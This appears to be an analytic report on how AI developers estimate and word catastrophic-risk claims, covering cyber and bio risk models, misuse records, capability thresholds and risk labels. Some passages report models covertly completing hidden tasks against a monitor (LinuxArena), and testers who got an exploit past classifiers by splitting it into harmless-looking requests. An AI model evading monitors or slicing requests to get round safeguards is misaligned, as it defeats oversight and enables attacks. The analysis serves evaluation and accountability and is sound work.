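Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the nine models, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts for the other eight models, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model. There, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human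 experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The report acknowledges that the other eight models may therefore underestimate the effect of AI.

In seven of the nine models, AI systems available in late 2025 raised the expected losses. The two exceptions were espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large companies. One explanation in the simulated experts' responses was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their estimates also had narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which removed some very high values and lowered the average. This second effect comes from the method, so the two results are poor evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

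The risk models also give attackers unrestricted access to the AI, with no safeguards, and leave out improvements that defenders might make in response. These omissions probably make the estimates of added risk too high, while the simulated experts' caution probably makes them too low. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. The estimates for "current" AI are also becoming outdated, because that AI solved about 55% of Cybench and the strongest AI systems now take over whole simulated networks. The higher estimates for AI that solves both of the project's hacking tests are probably closer to the present situation.

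### What recorded misuse adds

Unlike trials and forecasts, records of misuse come from real attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, surveillance, conventional weapons and biological misuse. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces. *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) describes other cases with links to China, Russia and Yemen.

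Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September of that year. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. The word "reported" in the title matters because earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI and Google also publish accounts of how people misuse their models. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI models and the AI platform Hugging Face was an accident, so it should not be counted as misuse.

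Such cases prove that people misuse these models, and they show analysts which actors and methods to include in a threat model. They do not show how common misuse is. The number of cases a company detects depends on how many there are and on how many it catches:

detected cases = actual cases × detection rate

If a company detects 20 operations and catches half of them, there were about 40 in total. If it catches 1%, there were about 2,000. A rise from 20 detected operations to 40 could mean that misuse has doubled, or that the company has become twice as good at finding it.

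Published cases are also only some of the detected ones. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so counting them would not even give the number it detected. Estimating how often misuse succeeds would require a record of failed attempts and of what happened after the attacker left the chat. The espionage case comes closest to providing this, because Anthropic reported the approximate number of targets, but one campaign selected for being unusual cannot show how often campaigns in general succeed.

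According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds misuse through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Careful attackers are more likely to escape all of these, so the recorded cases probably overrepresent careless attackers. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no record with any AI company.

Companies could make their counts of misuse cases much more informative by estimating, even roughly, what share of cases they detect. One way is to have testers pose as attackers without warning the monitoring team, and count how many the team catches. Another is to compare two independent sources of detection. Suppose software flags 60 operations and outside partners report 20, of which the software had already flagged 12. The software caught 60% of the operations the partners reported. If it also caught 60% of all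 operations, the total is about 100. If some attackers are good at avoiding both sources, the true total is higher.

An absence of cases also needs careful interpretation. Anthropic's September report describes no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit distillation (using a model's outputs to train another). This might be because the safeguards and access restrictions worked. But attackers also had less time to use these models, since Anthropic announced the first Mythos model only in April 2026, and the report includes only a selection of cases.

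### The inputs that matter most

Righetti's ranges show which parts of his estimate are the least certain:

| Input | 90% range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with enough money | 40,000 to 400,000 | 10 |
| How many of them would try in a year | 0.03 to 3 per million | 100 |
| Chance that a released virus causes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 4 |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 100,000 to 10 million | 100 |

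The number of people who would try and the number of deaths are by far the most uncertain inputs, and neither is a property of the AI model. Righetti also attributes the wide range of his results mainly to these two. His reviewers' ranges widened at each step of the estimate, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a hundred for the annual probability and a thousand for expected deaths.

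When several quantities are multiplied, the most uncertain one largely determines the uncertainty of the result. Suppose two independent quantities each follow a skewed (log-normal) distribution, and the first is uncertain by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. Their product is uncertain by a factor of about 170. Learning the second exactly would reduce this only to 100, whereas learning the first would reduce it to 10. Better tests of a model's capability reduce the smaller uncertainty, so they can show that the risk has risen but can't do much to narrow an estimate of its absolute level.

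Murray and colleagues found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage contributed similarly to the uncertainty in the cyber risk models. However, the human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attacks, than about probabilities, partly because only probabilities are capped at 100%.

When the range is wide, the choice between the median and the average also matters. Righetti's 2,000 expected deaths a year is the median of his simulations, with a 90% interval from 146 to 35,000. If the distribution is roughly log-normal, its average is about four times the median, because a few very bad possibilities raise it. Someone comparing the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents should use the average.

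### The charge of false precision

Critics object that such figures make guesses look like measurements. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on AI and biological risk and found it to be at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. According to a developer's safety policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, this research covers access to information but not the rest of the chain, and does not systematically compare AI with tools such as the internet. Later work has partly addressed these criticisms. Uplift trials now include groups with only the internet, and Righetti models the whole chain. But the trials supply only one of his inputs, and the most uncertain ones are still based on judgement.

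There are good reasons to distrust that judgement. Righetti himself notes that two analysts, Bunn and Mueller, used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median biological-risk expert put the probability of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%. A risk estimate can therefore depend more on whom researchers ask than on what they learn about an AI model.

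For rare events, history can't settle these disagreements. If 50 years pass without an attack of the kind Righetti describes, the 95% upper bound on the annual probability is still about 6%, far above both his estimates. Forecasts about cybercrime are easier to check because attacks are frequent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If recorded losses stay level, people can see that something in the model was wrong. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage is much harder to disprove.

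The main reply to the critics is that refusing to give a number does not avoid the judgement. Suppose that a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would halve the chance of an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. On average, it prevents more damage than it costs if

0.5 × P × $100 billion > $50 million

which is true whenever the annual probability, P, is above 0.1%. A company that rejects the safeguard because of its cost is acting as though P were lower, whether or not anyone there has said so. Writing the number down lets an outsider ask where it came from. It also lets experts find the exact input on which they disagree, as the two groups in the malware pilot did.

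This reply justifies publishing an estimate with its range and reasoning, but it does not make the estimate accurate. The critics are right that nobody knows enough to give a figure as precise as 1.05%. Their objection is strongest when a decision depends on the exact value, and much weaker when the whole range leads to the same choice. Righetti's interval for the AI system without new safeguards runs from 0.15% to 12.75%, all of it above the 0.1% at which the safeguard pays for itself. His interval without the AI system runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, which includes that threshold, so the choice would depend on inputs that he could only guess.

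## How published reports word their claims

Unlike Righetti and the forecasters, developers rarely put a number on the probability of harm. Their reports mostly give verdicts, such as that a model has reached a threshold or that a risk is low. A verdict combines test results with judgement, and an outsider can check it only if the wording makes clear what kind of claim it is.

### Ten conclusions from four developers

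The table below lists conclusions about biology, chemistry, hacking and AI research. Anthropic's come from its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's from its August and September statements about GPT-6 Astra. The conclusion about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is a paraphrase from ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' documents. Meta's are headline findings from its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* and its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a version that coordinates several agents.

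The table shows how the four companies word their conclusions. All four have since released newer models, so it is not evidence of what their best models can do today. The statements are prominent, and there are too few to measure how common each kind of claim is. In Anthropic's policy, CB-1 is the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 is the threshold for help with novel ones.

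| Developer and subject | Wording | Kind of claim | Evidence given | What a reader still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "may cross the CB-1 threshold" | Possibility, hedged | Automated scores above a set mark, expert ratings | How much help counts as significant |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | Absence of a capability | Expert ratings, a team exercise, human comparison scores | The result that would reverse the verdict |
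| Anthropic, hacking | "245 full exploits out of 250 trials" | Frequency | Count, rate, results for two older models | An interval, and how many different flaws the model used |
| Anthropic, hacking | "yet to see novel offensive capability" | What testers have observed | In-house tests | A definition of "novel" |
| Anthropic, AI research | "does not seem close to being able to substitute" for its researchers | Absence, by judgement | Daily use by staff, an in-house test | A way for outsiders to check the judgement |
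| OpenAI, hacking (August) | "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | State of the evidence | Preliminary tests, expert assessments | How near the results came to the threshold |
| OpenAI, hacking (September) | "can find" unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" | Possibility, with a claim of breadth | Detailed results for two products | The number of systems tried, and attempts on each |
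| ConductAtlas on Google, hacking | Reached the alert threshold but not the critical level | Possibility and absence | Stronger capabilities than the previous model | The distance between the two levels |
| Meta, three risk areas | "acceptable levels of residual risks" | Probability, plus a value judgement | A broad set of tests | The estimated risk and the acceptable limit |
| Meta, three risk areas | "retains the same risk thresholds" | Unclear | Tests in the same areas | Whether the capability, the risk or only the rating is unchanged |

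Only the exploit count gives a success rate. Four of the ten conclusions are wholly or partly claims that a capability is absent or that nobody has seen it. Such claims need the most evidence.

Meta's two conclusions are the hardest to interpret. A model cannot retain a threshold, because thresholds are part of a company's policy, so the sentence probably means that the new version is in the same risk category as the old one. "Acceptable" is also hard to interpret, because two people who agree on the probability of harm may disagree about whether to accept it. The Muse Spark conclusion does state one important condition, which is that it covers only the model's deployment within the Meta AI product.

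OpenAI's September wording is slightly looser than its own threshold. The threshold requires a model to work "without human intervention", whereas OpenAI describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which allows for occasional intervention. The September wording is more accurate for the browser attack, because experts had to tell Astra to try again on the official release.

The same company may also word a claim differently for different readers. In the system card, Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1. On the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, it tells customers that the newer model's capabilities are "advanced enough that they could be misused" to build dangerous bioweapons or create wide-reaching cyberattacks. The wording may differ partly because the newer model is stronger. But "could be misused" doesn't specify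 a user, success rate or safeguards, so readers of the product page may infer a more alarming claim than readers of the card, or almost no claim.

### Results that say how often

The exploit count is the clearest statement in the table. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 crashes from 50 categories in an old version of the Firefox browser and ran five attempts per category. The test used only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that normally contains an attack. Mythos 5.1 produced a full working exploit in 98% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Claude Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Claude Opus 5.

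If the 250 attempts were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval would be about 95% to 99%. They may not be independent, because the model could survey all the crashes and choose one to develop, so a single easily exploited flaw could account for many of the successes. The 98% measures how often the model turns this collection of crashes into an exploit, and doesn't show that it can exploit 98% of browser flaws.

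Even a precise count depends on the definition of success. In another in-house test, Anthropic asked models to find and exploit flaws in open-source programs, starting from about 830 entry points. Mythos 5.1 made at least some progress in 78.7% of trials, about the same as the older Mythos 5 and Opus 5. It gained full control of the program's execution on only 17 targets, or about 2% of the entry points, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. A writer could therefore make the case for either little change or progress by choosing which figure to quote.

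Companies also count successes differently on the same benchmark. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench under a rule that gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeded. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports full exploits in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. Half of the runs used a mode in which the software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early. A model that succeeded in 54% of runs on every flaw would score about 98% under the any-of-five rule, so the two published scores are weak evidence of which model is better.

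The best-worded negative conclusion in the card is by METR, which assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. METR concluded that the model is probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". "Fully" and "reliably" leave open partial or occasional success, and "multiple weeks" specifies the length of the work. METR adds that the model probably speeds researchers up noticeably, which makes it harder to misread the finding as "no effect". Next to the conclusion, the card states that METR had ten working days of access, ran a small number of tests itself and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

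Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 "does not provide an uplift on cyber tasks" relative to Claude Opus 4.8 is less careful. When Fable's classifiers flag a hacking request, the older Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, and the classifiers consistently flagged the company's capability tests. These tests are good evidence about requests that the classifiers catch, but a claim of no uplift also has to cover the requests they miss.

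Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours looking for such requests. They sent the model over 6,500 requests but got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they broke the task into harmless-looking pieces that the policy allows. Four of these sessions ended in a working exploit, after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well unaided. That may be right, but the card gives no results for a control group of testers who had only the weaker model.

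### How threshold definitions mix the claims

Much of the ambiguity in these verdicts comes from the definitions behind them. A model meets CB-1 if it has "the ability to significantly help" people with basic technical training make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". "Ability" makes this a possibility claim, "significantly help" makes it a claim about uplift too, and "serious potential" adds something close to a probability. A rise from 5% to 10% in the share of novices who succeed would double the number of capable people. The definition does not specify whether that is significant help, so two developers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model meets CB-1.

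CB-2 concerns what a team could do with a model. The model must be able to replace the scarce specialists whose expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to developing novel weapons. Anthropic describes a well-resourced team completing the whole process, from design to deployment, without one of the few world-leading experts it would otherwise need. No ethical test can closely reproduce that process, so all the evidence has to be proxy evidence. The word "currently" also makes the threshold depend on the state of the world. If another tool removed the barrier, the definition would refer to a different obstacle even though no AI model had changed.

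Anthropic sets two alternative conditions for automated AI research. Either its models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress undergoes "dramatic acceleration" probably due to automation. The cost limit is concrete, but "all" and "fully" set a far higher standard of reliability than "significantly help". A model that could do the work of 95% of the researchers would still not meet the first condition, so the company would have to rely on the second to register the change.

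OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking uses "can" together with "many", which refers to the number of targets, not the success rate. Suppose one model breaks into each of 50 hardened systems in 1% of its attempts, while another always breaks into one of them and never into the rest. Only the first model meets the threshold if "can" includes occasional success, and neither meets it if "can" requires reliable success. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, number of attempts or budget, so testers have to choose them.

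Google includes the likelihood of harm in its definition of a threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* defines critical capability levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protections. Whether a capability reaches such a level therefore depends partly on attackers and defences. A separate alert threshold lets the company report a warning sign without claiming that the model is already dangerous. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* similarly covers capabilities that "could lead to severe, large-scale outcomes". That condition is very weak on its own, because many ordinary capabilities could lead to such outcomes.

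A threshold for a whole test can also obscure partial success. One of Anthropic's automated biology tests covers ten pathogens, and a result reaches even "low concern" only if the model meets every grading criterion for all ten by at least one method. Mythos 5.1 did so for one pathogen. A model that succeeded on nine would also fall short, although one success might be enough for an attacker. Anthropic reports the full breakdown and plans to retire the test, partly because it doubts that a passing score means the designs would work.

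### The verdict on novel weapons

Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2 is a useful example of how evidence leads to a verdict, because the card is unusually detailed. Several results seem to count against the decision. In a design task with no dangerous content, the model's best designs beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants, and on a related prediction task its scores passed the 90th percentile. On a virology test it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22.

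A team exercise came closer to the definition. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The organisers concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agrees. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

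This is weak evidence that the model can replace specialists, which is what CB-2 is about. There were only five teams, the exercise stopped at a written plan, and no group worked without the model. Participants' guesses about what they could have done unaided are a poor substitute for such a group.

Anthropic gives four reasons for its verdict: the model rarely had original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresented the findings of papers it cited, and made plans that ignored practical limits. Experts found errors that users without the right knowledge would have missed. The biologists' median rating for usefulness was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the score for rare insights at the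 level of a world-leading expert.

These reasons fit the definition well, since someone who needs an expert to catch the model's errors has not replaced the expert. Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain about the judgement, and it applied stricter biology safeguards than it used for weaker models such as Opus 5. In June, it had called the same decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than its decision on known weapons. The main gap is that the card gives no rule connecting the ratings to the verdict, so a reader cannot tell whether a median of 3, a single rating of 4, or an exercise in which generalists won outright would have changed the answer.

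The same problem arose with the next model, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic also placed below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes from the model's card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict and asks what higher number would have changed it. He also doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in capability before it mattered. The low feasibility scores support the verdict more strongly than the time saved counts against it, since an unworkable plan may still take a long time to write.

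### From thresholds to judgements of risk

During 2026, Anthropic shifted its emphasis from whether a model has crossed a threshold to how much risk its models pose overall. It gave its reason in a February report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had decided to write such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". It would therefore meet the standard that applied above the threshold without first settling whether each model had crossed it. Its first general Risk Report, also from February, assesses how much catastrophic risk the company's systems pose.

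The change to risk judgements helps when a model is near a capability threshold, where a yes-or-no answer hides how uncertain the decision is and a developer has an incentive to say no. A risk judgement can also account for safeguards, which a capability threshold leaves out. Both assessments are subjective, but a risk judgement is broader. A developer has to judge the model's capabilities, its tendencies, the monitoring around it and the harm that might result, and then express all of this in a word or two.

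Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The wording for this risk goes back at least to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which was a practice run for the later reports.

| Date | Subject | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (Bowman and colleagues) | Models in use in summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
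| February 2026 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 (Anthropic) | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| July 2026 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | No new concerns; Fable 5 had been rated very low |
| August 2026 (Anthropic) | All models covered by the Risk Report | Low |
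| September 2026 (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |

Anthropic kept the label "very low" for about nine months, while twice noting that the risk had risen within it. A reader who saw only the label would have missed both increases. None of these phrases comes with a probability range, so "very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and nobody outside the company can tell how much higher "low" is.

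### What evidence could move a label

Anthropic says it raised the rating in August because of greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, and that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. The change did not follow from a test score. When the Risk Report came out, the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one of these incidents, which involved Mythos 5.

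Raising a risk rating when the best guess has not changed makes sense if the label describes average risk. Suppose an annual probability has a log-normal distribution with a median estimate of 0.01%. If the 90% range spans a factor of 10, the average is 0.013%. If new doubts widen the range to a factor of 1,000 and the median stays the same, the average rises to about 0.09%, seven times as much. If the label describes the median, added uncertainty alone should not change the rating. Anthropic does not specify whether it means the average or the median.

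A label can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. The August report disclosed that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on some traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers this the most serious disclosure in the document. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the cybersecurity side of the report, says the company retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. The February assessment had apparently assumed a protection that was partly missing. In the risk formula, this is an error in g, the share of attempts in which an attacker gets the model's help, and further testing of the model would not have revealed it. The likely harm is limited because contractors are a much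 smaller and better-known group than the public, but the same mistake would matter far more in a public product.

Test results are less likely to change the label when nobody has said in advance what result would be enough to change it. A main claim in Anthropic's argument about misalignment is that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. In a test called LinuxArena, where a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitoring system noticing, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had meanwhile improved its monitor. Against the new monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded without detection in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 15% of attempts in both settings against the old monitor.

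Anthropic concluded that its claim was not significantly weaker. That is reasonable on these numbers, because the monitor's improvement roughly offset the model's. But the claim is that the model's covert abilities are weak, and the comparison shows only that oversight improved about as much as those abilities did. If each new model is somewhat better at hiding and each new monitor is somewhat better at catching it, Anthropic could repeat this comparison indefinitely without ever finding that the claim had failed.

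The company does better in AI research, where it has named two figures in advance. It believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on an in-house test of diagnosing real engineering problems, so a lower score is evidence that a model can't replace them. It also looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that it can attribute to AI, and it reported in September that it had not observed one.

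In early November, METR estimated the speed-up at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as three, according to Mowshowitz, who objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not cross this threshold. That estimate is compatible with both "we have not observed a doubling", which sounds reassuring, and "we cannot rule out a doubling", which sounds alarming. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis, so a report that a developer has "met" the threshold should specify which one applies.

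It can be unclear whether a rating has changed. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the February conclusion on these risks as "very low". The August rating was "low", which looks like an increase, but ai.rud.is describes the rating as staying at "low" with less conviction. Readers can avoid this confusion only if each new report prints the old rating beside the new one.

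### What outside audits found

Critics already made similar points about the reports of 2025. McCaslin and colleagues, who proposed the STREAM standard, objected that details about the tests were missing. Ho and Berg objected that a biology threshold was hard to interpret. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website analysing the companies' tests, reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He argued that the reports mostly failed to support their safety claims, because the companies seldom explained how they concluded that a model was safe from results that often looked strong.

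At least one developer's reports have improved since these audits. For its main automated biology tests, the Mythos 5.1 card gives the number of attempts, the limits on time and text, and human comparison scores, and states in advance which scores would count as notable. It also includes the experts' rating scale. It identifies which results come from an earlier version of the model without safeguards, and notes that this version sometimes refused or underperformed. It gives reasons for its conclusion on novel weapons, which answers a large part of Stein-Perlman's criticism. It still doesn't answer the part that Mowshowitz also raised in November, about what result would have led to a different conclusion.

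METR's review of the February Risk Report differed from the 2025 audits. METR had access to unpublished material from Anthropic and assessed the whole argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. This does not mean that the risk was higher, since the claim could be true even if the published case for it was too weak. An audit of this kind can help a developer improve its case before a stronger model makes the conclusion doubtful. It is also more informative than an audit of the public text alone, because METR could check whether the missing evidence existed in unpublished material.

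A careful audit of reporting can still miss the most important problem. Auditors could have used a checklist to check whether the February report described the biological classifiers, but it would not have revealed that the classifiers had been off for some of the traffic. To find that kind of error, someone has to inspect the working system and compare it with the description.

### The developers' side

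Developers have good reasons for some of the gaps. A full account of a successful attack could help others repeat it, and publishing which steps of a biological task a model fails would show an attacker where to seek human help. Anthropic says it redacts text to avoid raising the risk of misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. The risk of misuse justifies withholding methods and targets, but seldom a number of attempts, a success rate or an interval. Protecting commercial information has more to do with competition than safety. It matters most for AI research, where Anthropic has redacted many of its leading measures of acceleration. Outsiders therefore have to rely on reviewers such as METR, which in this case also used a source it could not disclose.

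Developers also have limited time. OpenAI published its August warning about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion, which left no time to polish the case, but waiting would have kept the public uninformed. Anthropic skips slow methods such as uplift trials for some models that do not advance the frontier, because it thinks they would be unlikely to change the assessment. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the science as advancing so fast that any overview is a snapshot. A developer that promised exact cut-offs a year ahead might be stuck with a test that had become too easy, as happened to the tasks Anthropic once used to measure AI research ability.

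The strongest argument for relying on judgement is that no single test captures the capability of concern. Anthropic considers its automated biology tests necessary but not sufficient, and combines them with expert ratings, trials and exercises. For AI research, it gives most weight to its own staff's daily use of the model, in which they still see it make mistakes a good researcher would avoid. A single score would discard some of this information and encourage the company to train towards that score. But a company that draws on many sources can still state which observations would overturn its judgement, as Anthropic did with its 85% mark.

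Anthropic also says that once it has put in place the safeguards a threshold requires, it may spend less time discussing whether the model has crossed that threshold, because the answer would no longer change what the company does. This is sensible for CB-1, where the company treats its models as having the capability without being sure that they do. But a report that leaves the capability question open needs better evidence that the safeguards are switched on wherever people use the model, and for eleven months some uses of the model were not covered.

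## How to phrase and check each kind of claim

Developers could make most of these verdicts checkable by adding a sentence or two. The addition depends on the kind of claim, but it should always give the model version, the state of the safeguards, the task, the number of attempts, the budget and the remaining uncertainty. The examples below use an invented model, Model X, and invented results.

### Model sentences and checklists

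When a model has done something at least once, a developer could write:

> With its safeguards off, the March version of Model X took full control of our 12-computer practice network in at least one of 40 attempts, each limited to 20 million tokens. Two engineers replayed its commands on a fresh copy of the network and got the same result. The network had no defenders, so we do not know whether Model X could take over a monitored one.

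- Did someone confirm the outcome without relying on the scoring program?
- Did the model get hints, leaked answers or an unintended shortcut?
- Does the count include attempts that the testers abandoned or restarted?

A claim about a rate needs the number of successes, an interval and a cost:

> The March version of Model X, with its safeguards off and 20 million tokens per attempt, took full control of our 12-computer practice network in 12 of 40 attempts (30%, 95% confidence interval 17% to 47%). Attempts cost $30 each on average, or $100 per success.

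- Did the testers fix the number of attempts before they started?
- Did every attempt begin from a fresh copy of the network?
- If the result combines several tasks, does the report give the rate for each?
- Does the conclusion concern this network, or all networks like it?

If nothing happened in n attempts, the sentence should keep to "did not" and add an upper bound:

> The March version of Model X, with its safeguards off, did not take control of our monitored practice network in any of 60 attempts of 20 million tokens each. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on its success rate in this setup is 4.9%. We spent $1,800 on the attempts and three weeks improving the model's tools.

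How much testers spent matters because, as Irregular points out, a task still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one they abandoned after $2. Irregular would also count money spent on tools and on people who helped the model.

- How far did the best attempt get, and where did the others stop?
- Did the same test detect the capability in a model known to have it?
- How many failures were refusals, formatting errors or crashes?

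For a claim that people did better with the model, readers need both groups' results:

> We randomly assigned 120 computing graduates without security training to two groups. Each person had eight hours for one attempt at a simulated intrusion. Of the 60 who had the March version of Model X with its safeguards off, 24 succeeded (40%). Of the 60 who had only the internet, 12 succeeded (20%). The difference is 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 36).

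*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adopts a standard list of four kinds of validity and adds a principle of transparency, repeatability and verification. The four kinds translate into these questions:

- Is the difference larger than chance would explain, and large enough to matter?
- Could dropouts, or secret use of AI in the internet group, explain it?
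- Does the task measure the skill that the threat model depends on?
- To which other people, models and settings does the result apply?

Task design deserves particular attention. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift trials in biology and chemistry, and many considered written plans a highly dubious substitute for realistic routes to harm.

Finally, a claim about the probability of harm has to define an event and a period:

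> We estimate a 2% probability (90% range 0.3% to 10%) that criminals using the March version of Model X will carry out a cyberattack in 2027 that causes more than $100 million in insured losses. The estimate covers the public product with its current safeguards and assumes 50 to 500 serious attempts by groups with up to $100,000 each. We estimate a 1.2% probability that these groups would carry out such an attack if they did not have Model X.

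- Will an outsider be able to tell, at the end of 2027, whether the event happened?
- Which inputs come from data and which from judgement?
- Is the central figure a median or an average?
- How much would the estimate rise if the safeguards failed?

### Four sentences rewritten

The sentences on the left are invented, but typical of model reports.

| Before | After | What the author is committed to | What would show it wrong |
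|---|---|---|---|
| "The model can compromise corporate networks." | "With safeguards off and one employee's password, the May version took over each of three simulated company networks at least once in ten attempts costing up to $50 each. None had defenders, so results on defended networks may differ." | Three confirmed successes, with no claim about rates or real networks | A replay fails on any of the three networks, or the logs show that a person guided the attack |
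| "We found no evidence that the model can assist weapons development." | "With safeguards off, the May version wrote no workable plan for a harmless substitute project in 300 attempts of 5 million tokens each. We rule out a success rate above 1% in this setup, at 95% confidence." | An upper bound for one task and one setup | Fresh attempts show a rate clearly above 1%, or experts find a workable plan that the graders missed |
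| "The model offers only limited uplift to novices." | "We gave 200 novices 20 hours for one attempt at the task. With the May version, safeguards off, 15% finished; with the internet alone, 11% did. The difference was 4 points (95% interval −5 to 13), so we cannot rule out the 10-point rise that we had said would matter." | An inconclusive result, and 10 points as the difference that matters | The internet group had used AI, or the count omits people who dropped out |
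| "The risk of catastrophic misuse remains very low." | "We put the chance that someone uses the May version, in our public product with its current safeguards, to kill more than 1,000 people in 2027 at 0.1% (90% range 0.01% to 1%), up from 0.05% for 2026. We assume 5 to 50 serious attempts by groups with under $1 million. We will revise this if testers get past the safeguards in over 5% of attempts." | A figure, a direction of change and a trigger for revision | An attack of this kind would count heavily against it, and a safeguard test above 5% would show that an input was wrong |

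Two of the rewrites change what the reader would conclude. "Only limited uplift" made an inconclusive trial sound reassuring. The new sentence would remain accurate whichever way a larger trial settled the question. In the last row, "remains very low" hid that the estimate had doubled.

### What STREAM requires

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Each criterion gives half a point for meeting a minimum and full credit for also meeting further requirements. Three criteria cover the model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation. Four others directly affect how a developer words its conclusions.

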